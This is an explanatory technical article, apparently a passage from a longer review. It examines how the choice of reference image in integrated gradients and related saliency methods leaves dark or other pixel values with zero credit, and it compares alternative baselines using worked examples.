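Integrated gradients has the same gap when the reference image is black, as in the killer whale example. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, the source of that example, includes an interactive figure in which readers choose the reference colour. Pixels of the chosen colour stay dark on the map, even where they are part of the main object.

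Comparing maps made with different references is more informative than looking at a single map. If a network ignored a pixel, the gradient for that pixel would be zero on every path, and the pixel would get no credit under any reference. So if a black pixel gets credit with a white reference but none with a black one, the network does respond to it, and the zero credit comes from the choice of a black reference.

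Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019) published a similar comparison on ImageNet photographs in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*. Integrated gradients, with a black reference and 200 steps, failed to highlight black pixels. Their alternative, expected gradients, averages over many reference images, so it does not force the attribution of any single colour to zero. Three of the five authors also wrote the article with the whale, and both teams used Inception V4 with weights from the same library, so the two demonstrations together provide little more evidence than one.

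A separate group saw the effect in another network, DenseNet121. Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020) report in *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* that integrated gradients with a zero reference mostly failed to highlight dark objects. They describe this reference as a black image, although zeros would represent the average colour on normalised inputs like theirs. The failure to highlight dark objects suggests that their reference really was black or close to it.

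Goh and colleagues also compared references on 1,000 ImageNet images. They replaced the highest-scoring regions with random values and recorded how far the class score fell. The zero reference did worse than random noise on both networks they tried. These results are averages over objects of every brightness, so they do not show how much of the difference came from dark objects.

### Dark skin lesions

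Leaving dark regions out of an explanation matters more when the diagnosis depends on them. In *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020) trained a network to distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from two harmless kinds of lesion. They rejected a black reference because black is strongly associated with melanoma. They argue that the lesion's distance from the reference would be close to zero, and so would its credit.

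They used random noise as the reference and published no map made with a black reference, so their argument relies on the formula. With a black reference, the formula gives zero credit only to a lesion that is truly black, and it would dim a brown one. In a colour channel where a lesion pixel has a value of 60 and the surrounding skin has a value of 200, the lesion pixel would get 30% of a skin pixel's credit if their average gradients were equal.

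A black reference could also hide a network's mistakes. Some of Margeloiu and colleagues' maps highlighted dark patches and hairs, which they list as failures. A developer would want to know if a network was diagnosing cancer from body hair. With a black reference, black hairs would get almost no credit, so the developer could miss the problem.

The same researchers say black references are common for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. Small haemorrhages, one sign of the disease, look darker than the surrounding retina, so they would lose some credit too. The amount would depend on the network's gradients.

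The problem also arises outside images. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* imagines a model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's level is 0 and the reference is also 0, integrated gradients attributes none of the predicted risk to blood sugar.

### Why the fault is easy to miss

Smilkov and colleagues warned that multiplying the gradient by the pixel value can copy the photograph's outlines into the map. A bright bird against dark leaves may therefore look well explained even if the gradient is mostly noise. Kim and colleagues saw a similar problem in their own method and had to raise the threshold above the 80th percentile to get maps that highlighted important regions instead of reproducing the image.

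They also checked that their maps depended on the network's decision by comparing the maps before and after an imperceptible change to each image, designed to make the network choose another class. The maps from Rectified Gradients changed a lot, which a copy of the photograph would not have done. But this check cannot detect a blind value, because a map can change completely between classes and still give every black pixel zero both times.

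Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a different check in 2018. The tester replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers layer by layer, starting at the output, and draws a new map after each replacement. As the network loses what it has learned, its map should look less like the original. Some methods' maps keep much of their structure even when all the weights are random.

Brocki and Chung suggest that the multiplication explains this, because the photograph stays the same while the weights change. They did not run the check themselves, but a short calculation supports the idea. Take two networks with nothing in common, so that the sizes of their gradients at a pixel are unrelated to each other and to brightness. Plain maps of gradient size from these networks have a correlation of 0. If each map is multiplied by the same photograph, the correlation becomes

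Var(x) × m² / (E[x²] × s − E[x]² × m²)

where E[x] is the average pixel value, E[x²] is the average squared value, and Var(x) is the variance, E[x²] − E[x]². The average gradient size is m and the average squared gradient is s, both assumed equal for the two networks. If the pixel values are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the gradients follow a bell curve centred on zero, the correlation is about 0.30. For a picture in which half the pixels are black and half are white, it is about 0.47. The photograph alone creates all of that resemblance.

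*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) repeated the check on networks with random weights throughout. It used rank correlation, which compares the order of the scores instead of their sizes. On ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, the map from one form of layer-wise relevance propagation had a correlation of 0.454 with its original map, the highest of any method tested. On VGG-16, the correlation for another form was 0.341. In both forms, the pixel value enters the calculation at the last step. That fits Brocki and Chung's explanation, but the experiment did not test how far the correlation would fall without the pixel value.

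The multiplication cannot be the only cause, either. Kim and colleagues cite a proof that Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at every layer, partly reconstructs the image without multiplying by the pixel values. A map that survives randomisation therefore gives reason to suspect the multiplication, and repeating the check without it is the direct way to test this.

### Current use

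Researchers still use black references and multiply gradients by the input, years after these warnings. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026), which explains vision networks through concepts, traces each concept back to the pixels using integrated gradients with a uniformly black reference.

Other recent work treats an image of zeros as the default reference. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compared three references on 500 ImageNet images, using a score that measures how the network's output responds as pixels are inserted and deleted in order of importance. Higher scores are better. Standard integrated gradients scored lowest with the zero image, at 0.156, compared with 0.272 with an image of the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph.

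*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) also uses zero as its default but found much smaller differences when it tested a modified method with twelve references. On one network, a similar measure came to 0.591 with an image of zeros and 0.587 with an image of ones. The best references varied between networks. Such averages can hide the problem, because a method may miss the black objects in a few photographs without changing the average much. An image of zeros is also not always black.

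Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) also use the plain product, in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, to find which parts of an image each group of units inside a network uses. They multiply the sensitivity at each pixel by the pixel's value and lay the result over the original photograph as a mask. For two groups associated with violins, the visible features included shiny wood and hands. A violin's fingerboard is usually black, so it could hardly have shown up under such a mask.

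## Is the effect a fault or what the method is meant to do?

With a black reference image, integrated gradients gives a black pixel no credit. Researchers disagree about whether this is an error. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) treats it as one, saying that integrated gradients "underestimates importance of darker pixels". *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* calls the blindness to the reference colour "central to the definition of a baseline", since nobody would want a method to highlight missing features. But in the next sentence, the article asks how to avoid giving that colour zero importance.

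### The case for zero credit

Sundararajan and colleagues define an attribution relative to a reference image. They reason that people blame a cause by comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. The reference image represents the absence of the cause, and for object recognition they choose a black image.

The defence of zero credit then takes three steps:

1. An attribution divides up the difference between the image's score and the reference's score.
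2. A pixel with the same value in both images contributes nothing to that difference.
3. Such a pixel should therefore get no credit.

The claim that an unchanged pixel contributes nothing is less obvious than it looks, because a pixel can stay the same and still determine how much another pixel matters. Take an image with a left pixel x₁ and a right pixel x₂, and the score

g(x) = (1 − x₁) × x₂

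which is high when the left pixel is dark and the right one is bright. The image (0, 1) scores 1 and an all-black image scores 0. With the black reference, integrated gradients credits 0 to the left pixel and 1 to the right one. Yet the right pixel's brightness counts only because the left pixel is black. If the left pixel were white, the score would be 0 however bright the right one was.

Defenders can reply that explanations of a difference usually leave out whatever stayed the same. Someone explaining why a barn burned down on Tuesday and not on Monday mentions the lightning but not the oxygen, although the fire needed both.

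Completeness alone does not require this division of credit. Suppose a method goes from the black image to (0, 1) in three stages: it raises the left pixel to 1, raises the right pixel to 1, then lowers the left pixel back to 0. The score g stays at 0 until the last stage, when it rises to 1. The left pixel, which is black in the final image, therefore gets all the credit and the white right pixel gets none, yet the attributions still add up to 1.

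Theorists have reasons to forbid such detours. Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen (2026) list a requirement called non-decreasing positivity in *Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)*, a paper on a generalisation of integrated gradients. If the score never falls on the way from the reference to the image, no pixel may get negative credit. The detour violates this for the score x₁ × x₂. That score is 0 all along the direct route from (0, 0) to (0, 1), but the detour would give the left pixel −1 and the right pixel +1. The requirement is sensible, and integrated gradients meets it. Still, the zero credit for an unchanged pixel depends both on which paths a method may take and on the demand that the credit add up.

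### Where the idea of a missing feature comes from

The defence treats a black pixel as missing. Researchers call this kind of absence missingness. It has a clear meaning in cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide a gain or a cost among the people who jointly produce it. A cooperative game assigns a value to every possible group of participants, called a coalition, and each participant is either in a given coalition or out of it.

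Integrated gradients corresponds to the Aumann–Shapley value, a rule from this field. Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley devised it for economies with so many participants that theorists can treat them as a continuous mass. The rule measures how much the total value would rise if slightly more of one group joined. Economists also use it to share the cost of a project among its users.

For example, suppose two towns share a water system that costs (q₁ + q₂)², where q₁ and q₂ are the amounts of water they want. If these are 3 units and 1 unit, the system costs 16. The Aumann–Shapley method scales both demands up together from zero and charges each town its demand times the average cost of an extra unit along the way. That average is 4, so the towns pay 12 and 4. If the smaller town wants no water, the system costs 9 and the larger town pays all of it. The smaller town has no reason to pay, because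 with zero demand it takes no part in the project.

A network needs a number in every position of its input, so a program can remove a pixel only by replacing its colour with another. Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, credit Ancona and colleagues with pointing out the resulting ambiguity. The replacement, or reference value, has to come from the range of ordinary inputs, so the same number can be a real reading or a placeholder for a missing one. If the placeholder is black, neither the network nor the attribution method can distinguish a deleted pixel from one that the camera recorded as black.

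This ambiguity also affects methods that use no gradients. SHAP, for example, switches whole patches of an image off and on and averages the changes in the score. Its inventors switch a patch off by painting it grey. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) points out that a patch already that grey must get zero credit, because switching it off changes nothing.

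The problem affects text networks less. These networks represent each word as a list of numbers, and Sundararajan and colleagues use a list of zeros as the reference. They note that this list does not correspond to any valid input. Real words therefore do not match the reference, whereas any photograph may contain pixels that match a black one.

### The case against it

The critics argue that a black pixel in a photograph carries information, because it records that little light reached the camera from that spot. If a classifier uses this information, a map that gives the pixel zero credit misrepresents the classifier.

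Mucsányi and colleagues illustrate the criticism with a photograph of a black camera. With a black reference, the camera's black pixels cannot get credit, although they very likely helped the network to recognise it. This is plausible, but a network could also rely on the bright rim of the lens.

The same textbook accepts zero credit in a simple linear model, because a feature with the value 0 has its weight multiplied by 0 and so contributes nothing to the score. According to Mucsányi and colleagues, deep networks are too complex for this reasoning. But the four-pixel example shows that it can also fail for a linear score, since the score there depends on black pixels that add nothing to the weighted sum. Zero credit is right in a linear model only if the value 0 means that nothing is there.

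The blood sugar thought experiment in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* shows how much depends on the meaning of 0. Suppose a model's predicted risk falls linearly from 1 at a blood sugar level of 0 to 0 at a level of 70, and stays at 0 above that. If blood sugar is the only input, completeness makes its credit equal to the patient's risk minus the reference's risk.

| Patient's level | Predicted risk | Credit with reference 0 | Credit with reference 90 |
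|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 35 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 90 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

With a reference of 0, blood sugar gets zero attribution for the patient at 0, who has the highest risk, and a negative attribution for the patient at 35, as if low blood sugar had protected that patient. Both attributions are correct as comparisons with a patient at 0, but no doctor would make that comparison.

A reference of 90 also has a blind value, since the healthy patient's level of 90 gets zero credit. Few people would object, because a normal level doesn't need explaining. Zero credit becomes a problem when the reader considers the reference value remarkable.

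The analogy with images is only partial. Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to check that the reference scores near zero. A black image usually passes this check, but a blood sugar level of 0 fails because its predicted risk is 1.

However, they also explain why a low score is not enough. An almost imperceptible change to a photograph of a microscope could give it an "elephant" score of zero, but it would still make a poor reference. They therefore want the reference to convey a complete absence of signal. They say that a black image does so because it shows no objects, and that an image of random noise does too, but that black may give cleaner pictures of edges.

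This argument is about an all-black image, but integrated gradients applies its conclusion to each black pixel separately. This is the weakest point in the defence of black as a stand-in for missing pixels. Black skin next to a white patch is good evidence of a whale, even though an all-black image may contain no evidence of one.

### White digits on a black background

Brocki and Chung base their objection on a broader premise, that red, green and blue values contain no intrinsic information about classes. If so, multiplying a gradient by these values adds no information about the classifier. The premise is reasonable for photographs in general, where a black pixel might belong to a camera, a shadow or the night sky.

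It is less convincing for the white-on-black digits of MNIST, where a pixel's value is roughly the amount of ink at that spot and 0 means no ink. Gradient times input then resembles the investment example, with ink in place of money. But this meaning comes from the dataset. In a scan of black digits on white paper, a value of 0 would mean full ink.

Missing ink can also be evidence. An 8 has strokes on its left side where a 3 has gaps. Let R be the amount of ink on the right and L the amount of ink where only the 8 has strokes, each from 0 to 1. Suppose the score for "3 and not 8" is R − L. A 3 has R = 1 and L = 0, so it scores 1, while an 8 has R = 1 and L = 1, so it scores 0.

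| Reference | Reference's score | Credit for the right side | Credit for the gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black image | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| An 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The black reference gives all the credit to strokes that the 3 shares with the 8. Using the 8 as the reference gives all the credit to the gaps, because only the gaps differ between the two digits. Each row correctly accounts for a difference of 1. The black reference is needed to explain why the network recognised a 3 instead of an empty image, and the 8 is needed to explain why it did not recognise an 8.

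### Why this score rather than the reference's score?

Morasso and colleagues call maps of this kind contrastive, meaning they compare an image with a neutral reference image. On this reading, each map explains why the image got its score rather than the reference's score. Changing the reference changes what the map explains, so two maps of one image can differ without either being wrong.

The contrastive reading answers several complaints about integrated gradients. With a black reference, dark pixels tend to get little or no credit because they are close or identical to black. The total in the four-pixel example is negative because the image is less dark than the reference.

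Gradient times input is harder to defend this way. It only estimates the change in score between the zero image and the actual one, and the estimate can be far off in a deep network. The user also doesn't have to choose a reference image, because the pixel encoding determines it. For the great grey owls that Brocki and Chung studied, the reference was a uniform mid-grey image, which few people would think to compare with a photograph of a grey bird.

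Integrated gradients compares an image with a reference, and the choice of reference can change each pixel's share of the score even when the reference scores zero. Sundararajan and colleagues write that if the reference scores near zero, the attributions can be interpreted as distributing the image's score among the pixels, without regard to the reference. This holds only for the total. For example, the score g(x) = (1 − x₁) × x₂ is 0 for both the all-black image (0, 0) and the all-white image (1, 1). The image (0, 1) scores 1, so the total to divide is 1 with either reference, but the white pixel gets all of it with the black reference and the black pixel gets all of it with the white one.

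Researchers define "neutral" differently, so the word does not settle which reference to use. Sundararajan and colleagues look for a score near zero. Morasso and colleagues define a neutral image as one on the decision boundary, where the network gives every class the same probability. With 1,000 classes, that probability is 0.001, so one image can meet both standards. With two classes, it is 0.5, so an image with a melanoma probability near zero would be neutral by the first standard but a confident "not melanoma" by the second. Morasso and colleagues add that even references that pass a check for neutrality can lead to very different attributions.

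A contrastive question can also be clear but not useful. Mucsányi and colleagues raise this objection to the plain gradient, which compares an image with an infinitesimally different copy. They see no reason why society would want that difference explained. The same objection applies to some uses of a black reference. An eye specialist asking why a retina photograph scored high is more likely to want it compared with a healthy retina than with a black image.

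### When "bias" is the right word

In statistics, an estimate is biased if it is on average higher or lower than the quantity it is supposed to measure. So whether a saliency map is biased against dark pixels depends on what the map is supposed to measure.

If the map is meant to measure each pixel's share of the difference from a black image, a black pixel's score of zero follows from the comparison and is not a bias. The zero is a bias if the map is meant to measure how much the classifier relied on each pixel, because every black pixel that the classifier used gets too little credit and none can get too much. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* assumes this second standard when it refers to underestimation, since the word implies that there is a correct amount above the map's score.

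A pixel can be dark on a saliency map because the classifier ignored it or because it matched the reference, or baseline, and the two cases look identical. Many readers probably assume the first, since the map usually appears beside the photograph with its bright areas labelled as important. If the caption doesn't name the baseline, they have no reason to suspect the second. *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (2026) argues that interpretation methods generally ignore the baseline and that this often leads to imprecise or incorrect interpretations. It identifies the baseline implied by each of several methods, including those based on gradients alone.

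Brocki and Chung placed black squares on photographs. The developer of that classifier would want to compare a photograph that has a square with the same photograph without one. A black reference image does not make this comparison, because it is also black where the square is, so the square's pixels receive zero attribution. If the reference were the photograph without its square, only the pixels inside the square would differ, and by completeness they would share the whole difference in score. Brocki and Chung were right to call the zeros a bias, given that they expected the map to show what the classifier used. If the map were presented only as a comparison with a black image, the zeros would not be a bias.

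Better captions would help only if people read them correctly. Kaur and colleagues found in 2020 that data scientists often misinterpreted attribution maps. Schut and colleagues, who cite this finding, recommend specifying exactly what a map should show and then checking whether the method's properties fit that aim.

Some attribution methods have a further limit, whatever reference is used. According to Schut and colleagues, Bilodeau and colleagues showed in 2024 that methods satisfying both completeness and linearity, such as integrated gradients, can do no better than random guessing at finding which change to an input would improve the outcome, or at detecting whether a model depends on a spurious feature. Linearity means that if one network's score is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. Schut and colleagues answer that their own method has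 both properties and still did best on a test that deletes pixels in order of importance, so the limit does not extend to every task. But many people want a saliency map to detect dependence on a feature, and for that task the result applies to pixels of every colour.

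## Dropping the product or changing the reference image

With a black reference image x′, integrated gradients gives the whale's black skin no credit because the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is 0 there. A user can leave this factor out, or keep it and choose a reference that isn't black. Without the factor, no colour automatically gets zero credit, but the resulting numbers no longer divide up the class score. Most alternative references keep the total correct but automatically give zero credit to another colour or another part of the picture.

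### Leaving out the product

Brocki and Chung repair Rectified Gradients by removing its last step, multiplication by the input. If Rᵢ is the filtered gradient that reaches pixel i, the original map shows xᵢ × Rᵢ and theirs shows Rᵢ. Removing the same multiplication from gradient times input leaves the plain gradient, ∂S/∂xᵢ. A black pixel can then score as high as a white one, and no pixel value automatically produces a score of zero.

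For the four-pixel classifier, the plain gradient is (−1, −1, −1, −1), which correctly gives all four pixels equal weight. However, its entries add up to −4, while the image's score is 2. A linear score has the same gradient for every image, including an all-white one, which scores 0 here. The gradient map therefore describes the classifier and contains no information about the particular image.

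Dropping the product also changes what the sign means. A gradient of −1 suggests that a black pixel's darkness supports the class, but that a white pixel's whiteness counts against it. A reader has to compare the map with the photograph to tell the two cases apart.

Saturation is also a problem again, as with the score min(x, 0.2), whose gradient is zero at x = 1. Gradient maps of real photographs are also speckled. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that this happens because the gradient fluctuates sharply between nearly identical images. To check, they gradually changed a photograph into a copy that looked the same to a person and recorded the gradient at one pixel along the way. The network classified every image on the path correctly, yet the gradient changed considerably.

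Their method, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient over n noisy copies of the photograph:

SmoothGradᵢ(x) = (1/n) × Σₖ ∂S(x + εₖ)/∂xᵢ

Each εₖ is an independent sample of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Smilkov and colleagues got the best-looking maps with σ at 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little improvement beyond 50 noisy copies. They compared maps by eye for a random sample of 200 images and found these more coherent than those from plain gradients or integrated gradients. They acknowledge that the speckle might reflect how the network decides.

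SmoothGrad has no blind value unless its result is multiplied by the image. Smilkov and colleagues published their comparison with and without that multiplication, because they consider the product sensible when a map is meant to show contributions to a total. Averaging does little against saturation, though. In the example with min(x, 0.2), a noisy copy of x = 1 has a non-zero gradient only if the noise pushes it below 0.2. With σ = 0.2, the noise must lower x by more than four standard deviations, which happens about 3 times in 100,000.

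A compromise is to run integrated gradients without multiplying by the distance from the reference. Morasso and colleagues recommend examining that distance and the accumulated gradients separately. Averaging the gradients along the path still reduces the problem of saturation. For the score (1 − x₁) × x₂ and the image (0, 1), the average gradients on the path from black are −0.5 and 1, whereas integrated gradients gives the black pixel zero. This method again gives up completeness, and it needs as many gradient calculations as integrated gradients. Its values also depend on how the pixels are scaled, as they do for any gradient without the product.

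### White and grey references

Anyone who wants the attributions to sum to the difference in score between the image and the reference has to keep the factor and change the reference. For a linear score with weight wᵢ on pixel i, integrated gradients gives wᵢ × (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), so the effect of each reference is easy to calculate. The table gives the results for the four-pixel classifier and the image (0, 0, 1, 1), which scores 2. The blurred copy treats the pixels as a row and replaces each with the average of itself and its two neighbours, repeating the end pixels at the edges.

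| Reference image | Its pixels | Its score | Attributions | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 4 | (0, 0, −1, −1) | −2 |
| White | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0 | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 |
| Mid-grey | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 2 | (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5) | 0 |
| Farthest valid image | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | (1, 1, −1, −1) | 0 |
| Blurred copy | (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) | 2 | (0, 1/3, −1/3, 0) | 0 |

A white reference suits this classifier well, because a white image scores 0 and the two black pixels share the whole score. On the killer whale, a white reference would give credit to the black skin but none to a purely white patch. Using white takes as much computation as using black.

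With a mid-grey reference image, both black and white pixels receive credit, and the sign shows which of them supports the class. Mid-grey pixels receive none, so this reference is a poor choice for a grey subject such as a great grey owl.

### Black and white together

*XRAI* (2019), by Kapishnikov and colleagues, uses a black and a white reference together. In its example, integrated gradients with only a black reference failed to credit the centre of a black beetle and credited bright background pixels instead. A pixel with value x is at a distance of x from black and 1 − x from white, so the two distances always add up to 1. Using both references therefore gives every pixel the same total weight and, according to *XRAI*, an equal chance of contributing.

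This argument leaves out the signs. The factors in the formula, x − 0 and x − 1, add up to 2x − 1, which is 0 for mid-grey, so for a linear score, averaging the two maps is the same as using one mid-grey reference. In the four-pixel example, the average of (0, 0, −1, −1) and (1, 1, 0, 0) is (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5). Averaging absolute values would give all four pixels 0.5 and leave no blind value, but it would break completeness, which *XRAI* relies on when it adds up attributions over regions.

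The black and white pair does better than a grey reference on some nonlinear scores. For (1 − x₁) × x₂ and the image (0, 1), each reference credits a different pixel, so the average is 0.5 each. This is reasonable because a high score requires both pixel values. A mid-grey pixel can also get credit, because the gradients may differ between the paths from black and white, which keeps the two contributions from cancelling.

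*XRAI* then ranks whole regions of the picture by their total attribution per unit of area. This also helps dark pixels, since a pixel with no attribution of its own still appears on the map if its region ranks high. The method requires two runs of integrated gradients and loses fine detail.

### The farthest image

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* tries a reference built to avoid matching the photograph anywhere. Each pixel value in it is as far as possible from the corresponding value in the photograph. On a scale from 0 to 1,

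x′ᵢ = 1 if xᵢ < 0.5, and x′ᵢ = 0 if xᵢ > 0.5

The distance |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| is then the larger of xᵢ and 1 − xᵢ. It is 1 for black and white and never falls below 0.5, so no pixel value automatically gets zero credit. Black and white pixels are still favoured over mid-grey ones, which have half the distance and would get half the credit if the average gradients were equal.

The reference also switches from white to black as a pixel's brightness passes 0.5, so nearly identical pixels can get opposite scores. A pixel at 0.49 gets +0.51 and one at 0.51 gets −0.51, although the four-pixel classifier treats them almost exactly alike. In a photograph of a smoothly shaded grey wall, the map would show a sharp boundary between evidence for the class and evidence against it, even though there is no such boundary in the wall or the classifier.

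The farthest image is also a strange stand-in for "nothing present", because it resembles a high-contrast negative of the photograph. Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, objects that it preserves a lot of information about the photograph, such as outlines. The network may recognise something in it, so the network's score for it may not be near zero. Each photograph also has its own farthest image, so the maps of two photographs are based on different reference images.

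### The blurred image

A blurred copy of the photograph looks more like missing information. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* takes the idea from Fong and Vedaldi, who blurred parts of an image to delete them. Each reference pixel is a weighted average of the pixels around it, so the factor becomes

xᵢ − (weighted average of the pixels around i)

A pixel gets no credit if it matches its surroundings, so no colour is ignored everywhere in the image. The article warns that this favours fine detail over areas of uniform colour.

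With a blurred reference, the centre of a large black object can get almost no credit because its blurred value is also close to black. If a black disc on a white background is blurred with a Gaussian whose standard deviation is 20 pixels, the σ used in the article's quantitative tests, the blurred value at the disc's centre is e^(−r²/800), where r is the radius in pixels. For a radius of 20, this is 0.61, so the centre gets a good share of the credit. For a radius of 60, it is 0.01, so the centre gets almost none, while pixels near the rim differ from their blurred values by about 0.5. The same happens in the four-pixel example, where the blurred copy gives credit only to the two pixels where black meets white.

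A blurred reference would therefore outline the whale and leave the middle of its body dark. A stronger blur would fill in the middle. As the blur increases, the reference approaches the photograph's average colour, which then becomes the blind value. A blurred reference takes no more computation than a black one, but the user has to choose the strength of the blur, which changes the map.

### Random noise

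A reference can also be noise, with each pixel value drawn at random from the valid range, so the blind value varies from pixel to pixel. If the draw for the four-pixel example were (0.7, 0.1, 0.6, 0.9), the attributions would be (0.7, 0.1, −0.4, −0.1). The two black pixels matter equally to the classifier, but the first gets seven times as much credit as the second because of the draw. About one in twenty black pixel values has a reference below 0.05, which makes its distance from the reference less than a tenth of the average.

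*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* recommends averaging the attributions over many randomly drawn reference images. This removes the chance variation of a single draw, but it also brings back a blind value shared by all pixels. The draws average 0.5 at each pixel, so for a linear score the attribution is wᵢ × (xᵢ − 0.5), the same as with a mid-grey reference, and any pixel with value 0.5 gets zero attribution.

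The article also tests noise centred on the photograph, as in SmoothGrad. The gradient is then multiplied by the noise alone, whereas the version of SmoothGrad with the product multiplies it by the noisy photograph and so still favours bright pixels. But when the score is linear, noise centred on the photograph gives pixels very little credit, because the reference is brighter than the pixel as often as it is darker and the differences mostly cancel. They would cancel completely if pixel values were not limited to the range from black to white.

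In the four-pixel example, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the attributions would be about (0.08, 0.08, −0.08, −0.08). A dark grey pixel at 0.3 would get less than 0.001. For a linear score, pixels across almost the whole range between black and white would get almost no attribution. A user concerned about dark grey objects would want the opposite. A deep network is not linear, so real maps made this way are not blank, but they show only effects that come from the network's curvature and from the ends of the brightness scale.

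Noise also varies independently from pixel to pixel, whereas neighbouring pixels in photographs are usually similar. The article suggests this may explain why maps made with noise look smooth, since the network can no longer use one pixel to represent a whole group.

### Training images as references

Goh and colleagues object that a black image is a statistical outlier for most trained networks, so a comparison with it seems irrelevant. They suspect that no fixed reference can be consistent for all inputs and also stay close to the data. Expected gradients, by Erion and colleagues, uses the training images themselves as references:

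EGᵢ(x) = average over x′ and α of [(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ]

For each term, the program picks a random training image x′ and a random point α between 0 and 1 on the path from x′ to x. It calculates the gradient there and multiplies it by the difference between x and x′. It then averages the terms. The reasoning is that someone who doesn't know a pixel's value should consider the values that occur in practice instead of assuming black.

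Completeness holds in a modified form, in which the attributions add up to the image's score minus the average score of the training images. That average is small for an ImageNet probability, so the attributions still add up to nearly the whole score.

Expected gradients needs more computation for a stable result. Erion and colleagues found that the attributions settled after 100 to 200 references on synthetic data with 60 features, and a photograph has far more features. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* used 500 references and reports that expected gradients still converged more slowly than integrated gradients with the same number of samples. It describes whether avoiding colour-blindness is worth the extra computation as subjective. Users also need access to the training images or similar ones. The images along each path are blends of two photographs, and the network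 never saw such blends in training.

### Whether expected gradients has a blind value

Erion and colleagues state that expected gradients "avoids forcing a particular pixel value to be unimportant". A linear score is the simplest test of this claim. The gradient is then always wᵢ, and the formula becomes

EGᵢ(x) = wᵢ × (xᵢ − μᵢ)

where μᵢ is the average value of pixel i over the training images. A pixel at its average gets zero, however large its weight.

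If the training images average 0.5 everywhere, the four-pixel example gives (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5), the same as with a mid-grey reference. If the training images were mostly dark, with an average of 0.2, the result would be (0.2, 0.2, −0.8, −0.8). The black pixels would get a quarter as much credit as the white ones, although the classifier treats all four alike.

For a network that isn't linear, let Gᵢ be the gradient at the random point on the path. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. This splits expected gradients into two terms:

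EGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − μᵢ) × average of Gᵢ − covariance of x′ᵢ and Gᵢ

The first term is the familiar product with the average training value as its reference, so it is 0 for a pixel at that average. The second term, a covariance, can still give such a pixel credit if the gradient depends on whether the path started from a dark image or a bright one. For a linear score, the gradient is the same everywhere, so the covariance is 0 and a pixel at the average still gets no credit.

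Non-linearity can help. Suppose a grey-feather detector's score depends on a single pixel x as 1 − |2x − 1|, which is 1 at mid-grey and falls to 0 at black and white. If the training values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average score is 0.5. By completeness, a mid-grey pixel gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, whereas a mid-grey reference would give it zero. Paths from darker images increase the pixel value where the gradient is positive, and paths from brighter images decrease it where the gradient is negative, so both add credit.

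However, a non-linear score can still give zero to some pixel value. For the score x², the average over the same training values is 1/3. A pixel at 0.5 now gets 0.25 − 0.33, or about −0.08, but a pixel at about 0.58 gets zero because its score equals the average. The pixel value that gets zero therefore depends on the classifier.

The claim is therefore correct as Erion and colleagues word it. No pixel value is guaranteed to get zero credit regardless of the classifier, unless the pixel never varies in the training images. But a pixel near the training average gets little credit wherever the network behaves almost linearly. For black objects, their method improves on a black reference. If a channel's average is 0.45, black is 0.45 away from it and white is 0.55 away, so the whale's black skin and white patch are weighted nearly equally. For a grey owl whose colour is close to the average,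 the improvement depends on how the network detects grey.

### References from similar images

*Local Path Integration for Attribution* argues that expected gradients gives too much credit to the background. Under the formula, a dark background gets no credit when the reference is black, because the two match. Expected gradients instead uses training images as references, and most of them differ from the dark background, so it gets some credit. Whether that credit is too high depends on how much the network uses the background. The paper's evidence for this claim is a small set of example maps in which credit falls outside the object, but a network may well recognise a whale partly by the sea.

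Its alternative, Local Path Integration, draws references only from training images that the network treats similarly:

1. The network processes all the training images, and a program stores their raw class scores.
2. A clustering algorithm sorts the images into neighbourhoods with similar scores. The paper used nine neighbourhoods for the network VGG-16 and seven for ResNet-34.
3. The program divides each neighbourhood into smaller clusters and keeps the image nearest to the centre of each, weighted by the size of its cluster.
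4. To explain a new photograph, the program finds its neighbourhood and applies the expected gradients formula with references from there.

The first three steps happen once per network. After that, the method takes about as much computation as expected gradients with the same number of references. In the paper's own test on ResNet-34, it scored better with five references than expected gradients did with twenty.

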